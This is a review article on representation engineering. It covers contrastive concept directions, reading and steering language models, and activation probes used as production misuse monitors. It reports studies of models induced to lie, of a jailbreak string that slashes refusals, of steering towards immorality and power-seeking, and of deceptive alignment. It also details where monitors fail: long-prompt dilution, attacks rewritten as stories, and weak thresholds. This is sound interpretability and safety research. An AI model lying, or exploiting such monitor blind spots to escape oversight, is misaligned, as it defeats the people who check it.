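# Representation engineering: reading and steering language models with concept directions, and detecting change after fine-tuning

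## How contrastive prompts yield a concept direction

Representation engineering is a family of methods for examining and controlling large language models through their activations, the numbers they compute internally. A researcher looks for a direction among the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as honesty, sentiment or refusal. The usual method is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else, then subtract the average activations for one set from the average for the other. Researchers can use the resulting direction to measure how strongly the concept is present in new text. Adding the direction to the activations while the model runs also tends to push the output towards the concept. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the field its name, and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges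 of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 papers.

### Activations as points in a space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which stack layers of the same form, often several dozen of them. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes an updated list for each token, and the model uses the last layer's list to predict the next token. The list that a layer computes for a token is called an activation, and the token's place in the text is its token position. A layer and a token position together identify one activation, for example the one at layer 12, position 7. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 320 activations.

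Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list, rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) calls this running sum, which starts as the token's initial list, the residual stream. Within a layer, attention first adds information from other token positions, and then a feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on each position separately. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to look, because halfway through the layers it holds the total of everything added so far.

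Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Each activation in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in many early experiments, has 1,600 numbers, and activations in large models can have tens of thousands. Distance, angle and direction have the same formulas in these larger spaces as on paper. The individual axes need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no particular reason to expect a single number, such as the 700th, to represent honesty, and researchers look for honesty along directions that may involve all 1,600.

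### From two sets of prompts to one vector

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher might put the same questions to a model twice, once under an instruction to be truthful and once under an instruction to lie. Prompts built this way are contrastive prompts. The extraction in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) is typical of current practice. For each behaviour it uses 20 questions, with five positive and five negative system prompts (a system prompt is a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation). The experimenters average the activations over all the tokens of a response, then average over all the responses in each group, and subtract:

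direction = mean of positive activations − mean of negative activations

The experimenters compute this mean difference separately at each layer, and they later evaluate the result on questions that are not among the 20. Other researchers use the activation at a single token, often the last one of the prompt, instead of averaging over the response. Two teams studying the same concept in the same model can therefore get different vectors because they chose different layers or token positions.

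Averaging matters because any single activation reflects much besides honesty, including the topic, the phrasing and the length of the answer so far. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that if the two groups have the same distribution along every axis unrelated to the behaviour, those unrelated parts have the same average in both groups. Subtracting one average from the other then removes them and leaves the difference in the behaviour.

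Real sets of prompts are finite and rarely match in everything but the concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept can contaminate the direction. The subtraction doesn't reveal this contamination, because it returns a vector for any two groups of prompts, including two that differ in nothing of interest.

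### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simple example, each activation is just two numbers. Two honest prompts give the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), and two dishonest prompts give (2, −2) and (0, 0). The honest mean is (4, 3) and the dishonest mean is (1, −1). Subtracting the dishonest mean from the honest mean gives (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

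**Reading** means scoring an activation by its dot product with the direction, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the direction has unit length, the score is how far the activation extends along it. The positive mean scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the negative mean scores 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2. A detector also needs a threshold, and a simple choice is the midpoint between these scores, 2.3. A new activation of (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, which is slightly below the threshold, so the detector classifies it as dishonest.

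**Steering** means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation and then running the remaining layers on the result. Adding twice the unit direction moves (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6) and gives a reading of 4.0, well within the honest range. Subtracting it would move the activation the opposite way. Papers define steering strength differently, so a strength of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the convention. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) takes the full difference as one unit, so a strength of 1 would move the example to (5, 5) and give a reading of 7.0. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) scales the added vector to a chosen multiple of the average length of the negative activations.

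**Projecting out** removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, give the general formula, in which R is the activation and v the direction:

R′ = R − (R · v / |v|²) v

For a unit direction, the fraction equals the reading. The example becomes (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A reading of 0 does not indicate dishonesty, since the dishonest mean has a reading of −0.2. Projecting out sets the reading to 0 instead of shifting it along the scale as steering does.

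Suppose the example were contaminated because the honest answers were also longer, and length alone shifted an activation by (3, 0). Honesty would then account for only (0, 4) of the difference, but the recipe would still return (0.6, 0.8). Any long answer, honest or not, would gain 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 on the supposed honesty score, which is more than a third of the gap between the two means.

The picture leaves out the later layers, which process the pushed activation in ways that no simple formula predicts. The reading of 4.0 describes the activation only at the moment of the push. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point against a common argument for steering. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, but that output depends non-linearly on what the layer reads, so a vector added at layer 10 does not simply travel to layer 30 unchanged. According to the note, steering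 often works to some extent, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments because the architecture does not guarantee it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), breaks it into two properties. Composition as addition means that when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger presence of a concept makes its vector longer without changing its direction. Together, these properties mean that an activation can be written as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one concept and each x is how strongly that concept is present.

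The activation (2, 1) from the example fits this form, since it equals 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6). The first term is honesty at intensity 2, and the second is another concept, say formality, at intensity 1. Reading recovers the 2.0. Steering changes it to 4.0 and leaves formality unchanged. Projecting out honesty leaves only the formality component. If activations really have this structure, all three operations do what their users want. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch present the hypothesis as grounds for hoping that the same kind of object could be used both to interpret a model and to control it.

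The result is clean only because the two directions are perpendicular. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions and a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for 1,600, but a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent these concepts with directions that overlap somewhat. In the plane, a third concept along (1, 0) would add 0.6 to the honesty reading for every unit of its intensity, and steering towards honesty would also change the reading for that concept. Bartoszcze and colleagues regard this as a practical difficulty for the whole field, since an intervention on one concept may shift others, and several interventions together may amplify or cancel each other.

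Papers also differ in how strongly they state the hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute because it covers only some features, so it gives little assurance that the next concept someone wants to measure will be linear. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. Most papers that cite the hypothesis assume it to justify their tools rather than test it.

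### Ancestry

Researchers were doing arithmetic with vectors that represent meaning before today's language models existed. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues studied word vectors, lists of numbers that a network learns for individual words, and found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Subtracting "man" from "woman" is in effect taking a mean difference with one example on each side. The pattern is less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Image-generation researchers found similar arithmetic, including a "smile" vector that they could add to a face in increasing amounts.

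The practice of defining a concept by examples came from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) defined concepts such as "striped" by collecting pictures of striped things and random pictures, then training a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The direction for "striped" was the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discarded any concept whose effect was inconsistent.

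Kim and colleagues built on linear probes, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, and the weights of a linear probe are themselves a direction. A 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the property is defined. They probed a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, because the network represented pieces as "mine" or "yours".

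In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used optimisation to search for a vector that would make a small, frozen version of GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. Such vectors reproduced the target almost perfectly when injected in the middle layers, but mostly failed at the very top or bottom of the network. Subramani et al. then averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews separately, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times the difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty", though at higher strengths the output often began to repeat itself.

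In 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues dropped the optimisation in *Activation Addition*. They ran GPT-2-XL on a pair of short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient (typically between 3 and 15), and added the result to the model's activations as it processed an unrelated prompt. In one test, they gave the model an opening about going up to a friend and added a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without the vector. They also found that adding the "Love" activations alone worked less well than adding the difference. Contrast therefore helped even with a single pair of prompts, and the larger sets used later mainly average out the peculiarities of individual pairs.

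### Fine-tuning, and how to score a detector

Steering does not change the model's weights, which are the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes. Fine-tuning changes them by training an existing model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. LoRA can carry out either method with fewer computing resources, because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices that add to them.

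After fine-tuning, the same prompt can produce different activations, and the direction for a concept may also have changed. Either kind of change is called drift. A researcher who extracted a direction before fine-tuning can keep using it unchanged, as a frozen direction, or repeat the extraction on the new model to get a refitted direction. The standard way to compare the two is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. If the refitted direction in the example were (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity with the old direction, (0.6, 0.8), would be 0.96. Unlike in two dimensions, two random directions in 1,600 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.025, so even a value of 0.3 is very unlikely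 to arise by chance.

A detector's false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of safe cases it flags. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 dangerous answers and flags 50 of 1,000 safe ones has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, and more than a third of its alarms are false. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random dangerous case above a random safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector can have a high AUROC even if no one has found a threshold that works, and a threshold set before fine-tuning can stop working afterwards even if the detector still usually scores dangerous cases above safe ones.

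Researchers use concept directions to read and steer language models. Since 2025, they have also proposed monitoring these directions during or after fine-tuning for warning signs that a model's behaviour has changed for the worse.

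## The view that models hold readable concepts

Zou and colleagues argue that a language model has internal representations of truth, harm, risk and many other concepts, and that these are consistent enough for people to find and read as concept directions. If they are right, researchers could check whether a model believes what it writes, which they can't determine from the text alone.

### Working from the top down

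Mechanistic interpretability, the best-known way of studying the inside of a network, works from the bottom up. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected components whose joint computation a person can follow step by step. Zou and colleagues compare this with the Sherringtonian view in neuroscience, which explains thought by the connections between individual neurons. They prefer the Hopfieldian view, which explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. For a transformer, that means studying the entire activation rather than how individual neurons produce it.

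Zou and colleagues mainly argue that concepts like honesty should be studied at a higher level than circuits. In principle, someone could derive human psychology from neurotransmitters or work out what a program does from its assembly code, but this is rarely a useful way to study either, and they expect the same of honesty in a network. They add that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work and had so far succeeded mainly with simple mechanisms. They also point out that networks often keep working after whole layers are removed, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This argument is weaker, because a network with spare circuits could also keep working.

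They hoped to improve safety. One long-standing worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. Good behaviour in tests can't rule this out, since a deceptive model would also behave well. Reading the model's activations might rule it out, provided the model represents its own dishonesty somewhere in them.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

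Zou and colleagues find directions with a method they call Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which they based on brain imaging. The experimenter gives the language model a task that should bring out the concept, records its activations, and fits a linear model to them.

The task depends on what the experimenter wants to read. Zou and colleagues use *concept* to mean something the model can rate in a text, such as truthfulness or risk. For truthfulness, the prompt begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", so that the model's rating would come next. When they gave the model scenarios without this kind of prompt, their readings of how pleasant each scenario was became much less accurate.

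A *function* is something the model does, such as lying or seeking power. To study a function, the experimenter runs the same text twice under opposite instructions. For honesty, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". The same statement follows both prompts.

For concepts, LAT by default reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer. The experimenter can also read the word for the concept itself, such as "happiness". For functions such as honesty, LAT reads every token of the response, on the reasoning that the model has to stay honest or dishonest as it produces each one.

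The choice of token can change the result substantially. In one test, Zou and colleagues had the user suggest a random answer before the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat model judged which of two scenarios was happier. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 57.7% when the model gave its rating in words, from 79.2% to 67.8% for readings at the last token, and only from 76.5% to 74.6% for readings at the word "happiness".

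The last step turns the recorded activations into a direction. LAT groups them into pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and scales every difference to length 1. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. If the scaled differences are d₁, d₂, … and their average is d̄, the first principal component is the unit vector v that makes this sum as large as possible:

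Σ ((dᵢ − d̄) · v)²

Zou and colleagues call v the reading vector. To score a new text, they normalise its activation in the same way as the training data and take the dot product with v.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this relates to a mean difference. The honest activations were (5, 2) and (3, 4), and the dishonest ones were (2, −2) and (0, 0). Pairing them in order gives the difference (3, 4) both times, or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling. But PCA first subtracts the average, which reduces two identical differences to zero. For functions, LAT therefore reverses the sign of every other difference. The data become (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), which average to zero and vary only along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the mean difference.

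For concepts, LAT usually pairs the examples at random. Some pairs then give true minus false and others false minus true, which has the same effect as the sign reversal. Pairs of two true or two false statements add only noise. The examples don't need labels, which Zou and colleagues see as an advantage because human labels contain mistakes and might be no guide to what a superhuman model represents.

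The method still needs a few labels at the end. PCA can't distinguish v from −v, so the experimenter needs labels to know which end means "true", and Zou and colleagues also use labelled examples to choose the best layer. The greater risk is that PCA returns the largest source of variation, even if that isn't the concept, whereas a mean difference uses the labels to focus on the concept. The main text of the 2023 paper puts the usual stimulus set at 5 to 128 examples (the appendix says 5 to 128 pairs), and an activation has thousands of dimensions, so a small sample can easily vary most in something irrelevant. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average for this reason.

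### Four kinds of evidence

A vector found by PCA might be unrelated to the concept. Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of experiment, borrowed largely from neuroscience and genetics, to test whether the two are related.

- **Correlation** asks whether readings predict the concept on new examples, preferably examples unlike those used to find the direction. A good score shows that the information is there. It doesn't show that the model uses it.
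- **Manipulation** adds or subtracts the direction and checks whether behaviour changes as expected. This is causal evidence, although a strong push may put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself.
- **Termination** removes the direction and measures how much performance drops, as researchers do when they study brain lesions. A large drop suggests that the model needs the direction. A small one is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.
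- **Recovery** removes the concept completely, then puts back only the direction. If the ability returns, the direction was sufficient for it. The hard part is the complete removal.

A direction can read a concept accurately and still have little influence on what the model writes. In LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, gave the most accurate readings but had the least influence on behaviour, since pushing along its direction hardly changed the model's output. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" did well at reading and manipulation, but removing it made no noticeable difference to accuracy. PCA and the mean difference did well in all three tests: reading, manipulation and removal.

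Manipulation experiments also need a control, since almost any large disturbance will change a model's output. In one of the 2023 experiments, LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a direction for memorised text lowered the share to 47.6%, while the control, a vector with the same numbers in shuffled order, lowered it only to 85.4%. Subtracting the memorisation direction reduced the model's accuracy on the dates of historical events only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the direction seems to have affected recitation far more than knowledge. Most of the paper's evidence comes from correlation and manipulation, with much less from termination and recovery.

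### Reading truthfulness in 2023

The main result came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used a version in which each question has several answers and only one is right. Standard scoring treats the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Large models scored badly, which left open whether they lacked the knowledge or had it and answered wrongly anyway.

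LAT scored every answer for truthfulness and selected the highest-scoring one. To follow the benchmark's rule against training on its questions, Zou and colleagues used other stimuli: 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, a school science test; five examples generated by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B; and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer. They also asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, from "very low" to "very high".

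| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 47.2% |
| LAT, science test | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| LAT, self-written | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

Three unrelated sets of examples, two of them tiny, gave similar accuracy. Zou and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness. They also conclude that the models scored low under standard evaluation largely because they were dishonest, knowingly giving answers that they represented as false.

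The ratings row complicates that conclusion. Reading the 70B model's activations raised its score by 39.9 points, but asking for a rating alone raised it by 29.3, so most of the gain came from asking a better question. In the 13B model, reading was only about as good as asking. Activations supplied nearly all of the gain only in the 7B model. A model can also get a low standard score without being dishonest, because a model trained to predict text will give a popular misconception a high probability if people often write it.

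The comparison was fairer on five ordinary question-answering benchmarks, because LAT and prompting got the same number of worked examples. LAT did better on average on all five. The gain was about 11 points on OpenbookQA and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, but less than one point on CommonsenseQA, where the 70B model did better with ordinary prompting. These results established that a linear reading could recover correct answers that the model did not give when prompted, at least in models that are now three years old.

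### From truthfulness to lies

A truthful model avoids saying false things, while an honest model says what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. A model that repeats an error in its training data may be honest but isn't truthful, and more training on facts might fix the error. A model that represents one answer as true but gives another is dishonest, and a benchmark that only checks facts can't be used to distinguish the two faults.

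To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements from an existing dataset and put them in the function template, which instructs the model to play an honest or a dishonest person. The resulting vector classified more than 90% of held-out examples correctly. Because those examples carried the same instructions, the result shows that the direction separates the two roles but gives little evidence that it detects lies the model wasn't told to tell.

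They therefore tried situations that gave the model only a motive to lie. They asked Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chat model without the usual safety training, what it would tell its teacher after copying a friend's homework, and it confessed. When asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, it claimed self-defence. Readings over the first 40 tokens showed clearly more dishonesty in the second answer. This is suggestive, but the two scenarios differ in more than honesty, and two conversations aren't enough to show which difference the readings reflect.

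Zou and colleagues' lie detector scores each token by adding up the honesty readings from the middle 20 layers and reversing the sign, so a high score indicates dishonesty. The detector responded to deliberate falsehoods, misleading statements and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). In one conversation the model's answer correctly gave its grade as D−, but at that token the model assigned a probability of 39.8% to D and 37.3% to C. Zou and colleagues infer that a tendency towards dishonesty can vary in degree, which the printed answer does not show.

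The detector also responded when the model merely discussed lying, for example at the words "say that I did better". A similar reading for immorality rose at "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that such readings may not reliably track intent. They demonstrated the detector on individual conversations and left a comprehensive evaluation to later research, so they reported no false positive or false negative rate.

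In a test closer to what companies now use, Zou and colleagues found a direction for harmful requests in Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They then added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) in the form of a nonsensical string of characters. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99% to 16%, but the reading still distinguished harmful from harmless requests more than 90% of the time. So the model's activations contained the information that a request was harmful even when the model complied.

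### Probes as live monitors

Developers could already catch harmful requests by having a second language model read the conversation, but this requires extra computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first such system added 23.7% more computation, with 0.38% more refusals of harmless queries. A probe adds less because it uses activations the main model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates the operations needed for a linear probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 4,096 numbers per activation. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, running a second copy of the 27-billion-parameter model as a classifier would take about 54 billion operations per token, more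 than 140,000 times as many.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using a method that needs so little compute. They trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. The probes were trained on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written and labelled. Unlike LAT, this training uses a label for every example. They then tested the probes on six quite different datasets, most of them written by people.

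Their preferred probe learns two directions. One sets how much weight each token gets, and the other measures how high-stakes the token is. In one prompt, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. A plain average over all tokens did nearly as well.

The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to act alone where false alarms affect users. They suggest a cascade, in which the probe checks every conversation and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. One such cascade sent 40%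 of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier and performed as well as that classifier did when it checked all of them.

Google DeepMind has since put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect attempts at cyberattack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that the simplest kind of linear probe, which averages its reading over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. This happens because a thousand harmful tokens among a million make up only 0.1% of the average. Another linear probe, which kept a running average and used its highest value, missed only 1.7% of the attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

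Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that passes activations through a small neural network, scores overlapping windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. Its overall error was 2.6%, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, had an error of 2.0% but cost more than ten thousand times as much. Sending the probe's least certain 8% of cases to Flash brought the error below that of either alone, though these estimates have wide uncertainty. The probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and Flash missed 21%.

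Anthropic's newer system also uses a cascade, with linear probes alongside separate classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it uses one-fortieth as much computation as a baseline classifier that reads whole exchanges, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

A probe can also catch more harmful text than a language model does. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the company Reflection AI that scores every token while the model, Beam, is working. With each monitor's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on over a million labelled passages about cybersecurity, while Kimi K3 got a written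 policy and one attempt at each passage. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, flagging 0.03% of them compared with the probe's 0.56%. Running on an extra graphics processor, the probe slowed Beam's output by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

This monitor has about 350,000 trainable parameters and carries a running summary from one token to the next, so unlike a concept direction, it has no single vector that stands for "harmful". Its success supports the claim that activations contain usable information about harm, but it is much weaker evidence that this information lies along a single direction.

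A good average score doesn't guarantee a usable alarm either. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retested activation probes at thresholds fixed in advance. On data from McKenzie and colleagues, a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only half of the high-stakes cases at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate under 5%. This is partly because Gao had only 69 safe cases to set the threshold with. If 5% of safe cases crossed a threshold, the chance of seeing none cross it among m independent cases would be 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% only when m reaches 59. With only ten more cases than that, Gao had to set the threshold high, and in the test just 1% of safe cases crossed it. Catching half of the high-stakes cases at that false positive rate is consistent with the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues found.

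Two other findings from Gao are harder to attribute to caution. False alarms accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. At a 5% false-alarm rate per check, a safe task has a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm in ten independent checks. And in a test of AI agents that had read malicious instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 dangerous cases at its 5% threshold. The sample is small, but it shows that a probe can rank cases well overall and still miss every dangerous one at a particular threshold.

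Some false alarms occur because the probes are sensitive to individual words. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they deleted "emergency". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

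All these monitors look for things that a second language model could also judge from the text, so their proven advantage is speed and cost. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether activations reveal any dangers that the text does not. Lying is the obvious candidate, but a probe for it is hard to validate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that researchers often fit truth probes only on tasks that call for truthful answers. In every such example the true answer is also the one the task prescribes, so researchers can't tell from the data whether the probe has learned to detect truth or the prescribed answer.

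## How a direction is used to steer a model

Reading a concept accurately from a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction, so Zou and colleagues also look at control. They argue that a reading method deserves more trust if pushing the model's activations along the directions it finds also changes behaviour, because this is causal evidence.

In one demonstration, a model answered honestly by default when asked which mountain is the tallest, but subtracting the honesty vector made it lie. When the prompt told it to lie, adding the vector made it give the true answer.

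### Three ways to produce the push

Zou and colleagues compared three controllers, their word for whatever shifts the activations. The first is the reading vector that LAT finds. The experimenter adds the same vector to the activations for every input, which takes almost no extra computation, but a shift that works on average may work badly for a particular prompt.

The second is the contrast vector, which the experimenter computes afresh for each input. The model processes the input under two opposite instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two sets of activations is the vector used to steer it. Steering layer 10 changes the input to layer 11, so a vector computed beforehand for layer 11 no longer matches the activations there. To steer several layers, Zou and colleagues therefore start with the earliest, apply its vector,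 and only then compute the vector for the next. This method takes more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

The third, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), moves that cost into training. The experimenter attaches small LoRA matrices to the model's attention weights and trains them until the activations end up, without any push, where a push would have put them. Let x be an ordinary instruction with its response, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the same text under the two opposite instructions. If R gives the original model's activations at one layer and v is an optional reading vector, then:

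target = R(x) + α (R(x⁺) − R(x⁻)) + β v

The bracket is the contrast vector, and α and β set the strength of each push. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the distance between the adapted model's activations and this target:

loss = ‖ m (R_LoRA(x) − target) ‖₂

Here m is a mask that excludes every token before the response from the loss, and the total loss is the sum over the chosen layers. In the two-dimensional example, with α = 0, β = 2 and the unit honesty direction (0.6, 0.8), the target for the activation (2, 1) is (3.2, 2.6). If the partly trained model produces (2.6, 1.8), it falls short by (0.6, 0.8), so the loss is 1. After training, the experimenter can merge the matrices into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed. The training text needs no labels for honesty, because the contrast comes from the instructions.

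If the controller is a vector, we also have to choose how to apply it. Zou and colleagues use three operations. The table gives the formula for each and its effect on two readings from the earlier example, with v scaled to length 1.

| Operation | Formula | Reading of 2.0 becomes | Reading of −0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | R′ = R ± v | 3.0 or 1.0 | 0.8 or −1.2 |
| Sign-dependent addition | R′ = R + sign(R · v) v | 3.0 | −1.2 |
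| Projection | R′ = R − (R · v / ‖v‖²) v | 0 | 0 |

Linear combination is ordinary steering, which adds the direction v to the model's activations or subtracts it from them. Projection removes the activations' component along v, as described earlier. Sign-dependent addition adds v when the reading along v is positive and subtracts it when the reading is negative, which makes the existing reading stronger. The experimenter can multiply v by a coefficient in linear combination and sign-dependent addition.

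### The 18.1-point gain on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues had used reading to recover many correct answers that LLaMA-2-Chat did not choose under TruthfulQA's standard scoring. They then tried to make the model choose those answers itself. They found the reading vectors and trained LoRRA using texts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to the benchmark.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
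|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Difference between two prompts | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector raised the 13B model's score from 35.9% to 54.0%, the 18.1-point gain reported in the paper's introduction. This was the best result on this version of the benchmark in 2023. The model's own choices were then about as accurate as LAT's readings of its activations. Zou and colleagues also report that prompting the model to be more truthful did not by itself raise its standard score, so subtracting the opposite instruction seems to have mattered. The fixed reading vector, the controller closest to the idea of one direction for one concept, raised the score by only 3.1 points on the smaller model and 6.5 on the larger.

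LoRRA also changed what models did in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that scores players for unethical acts as well as success. Training the 7B model away from immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its reward stayed almost the same (19.5 before, 19.4 after). Training in the opposite direction raised the 7B model's immorality score to 110.0 but barely affected the 13B model's, which went from 96.6 to 97.6. All scores are averages over 30 games.

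### Contrastive activation addition

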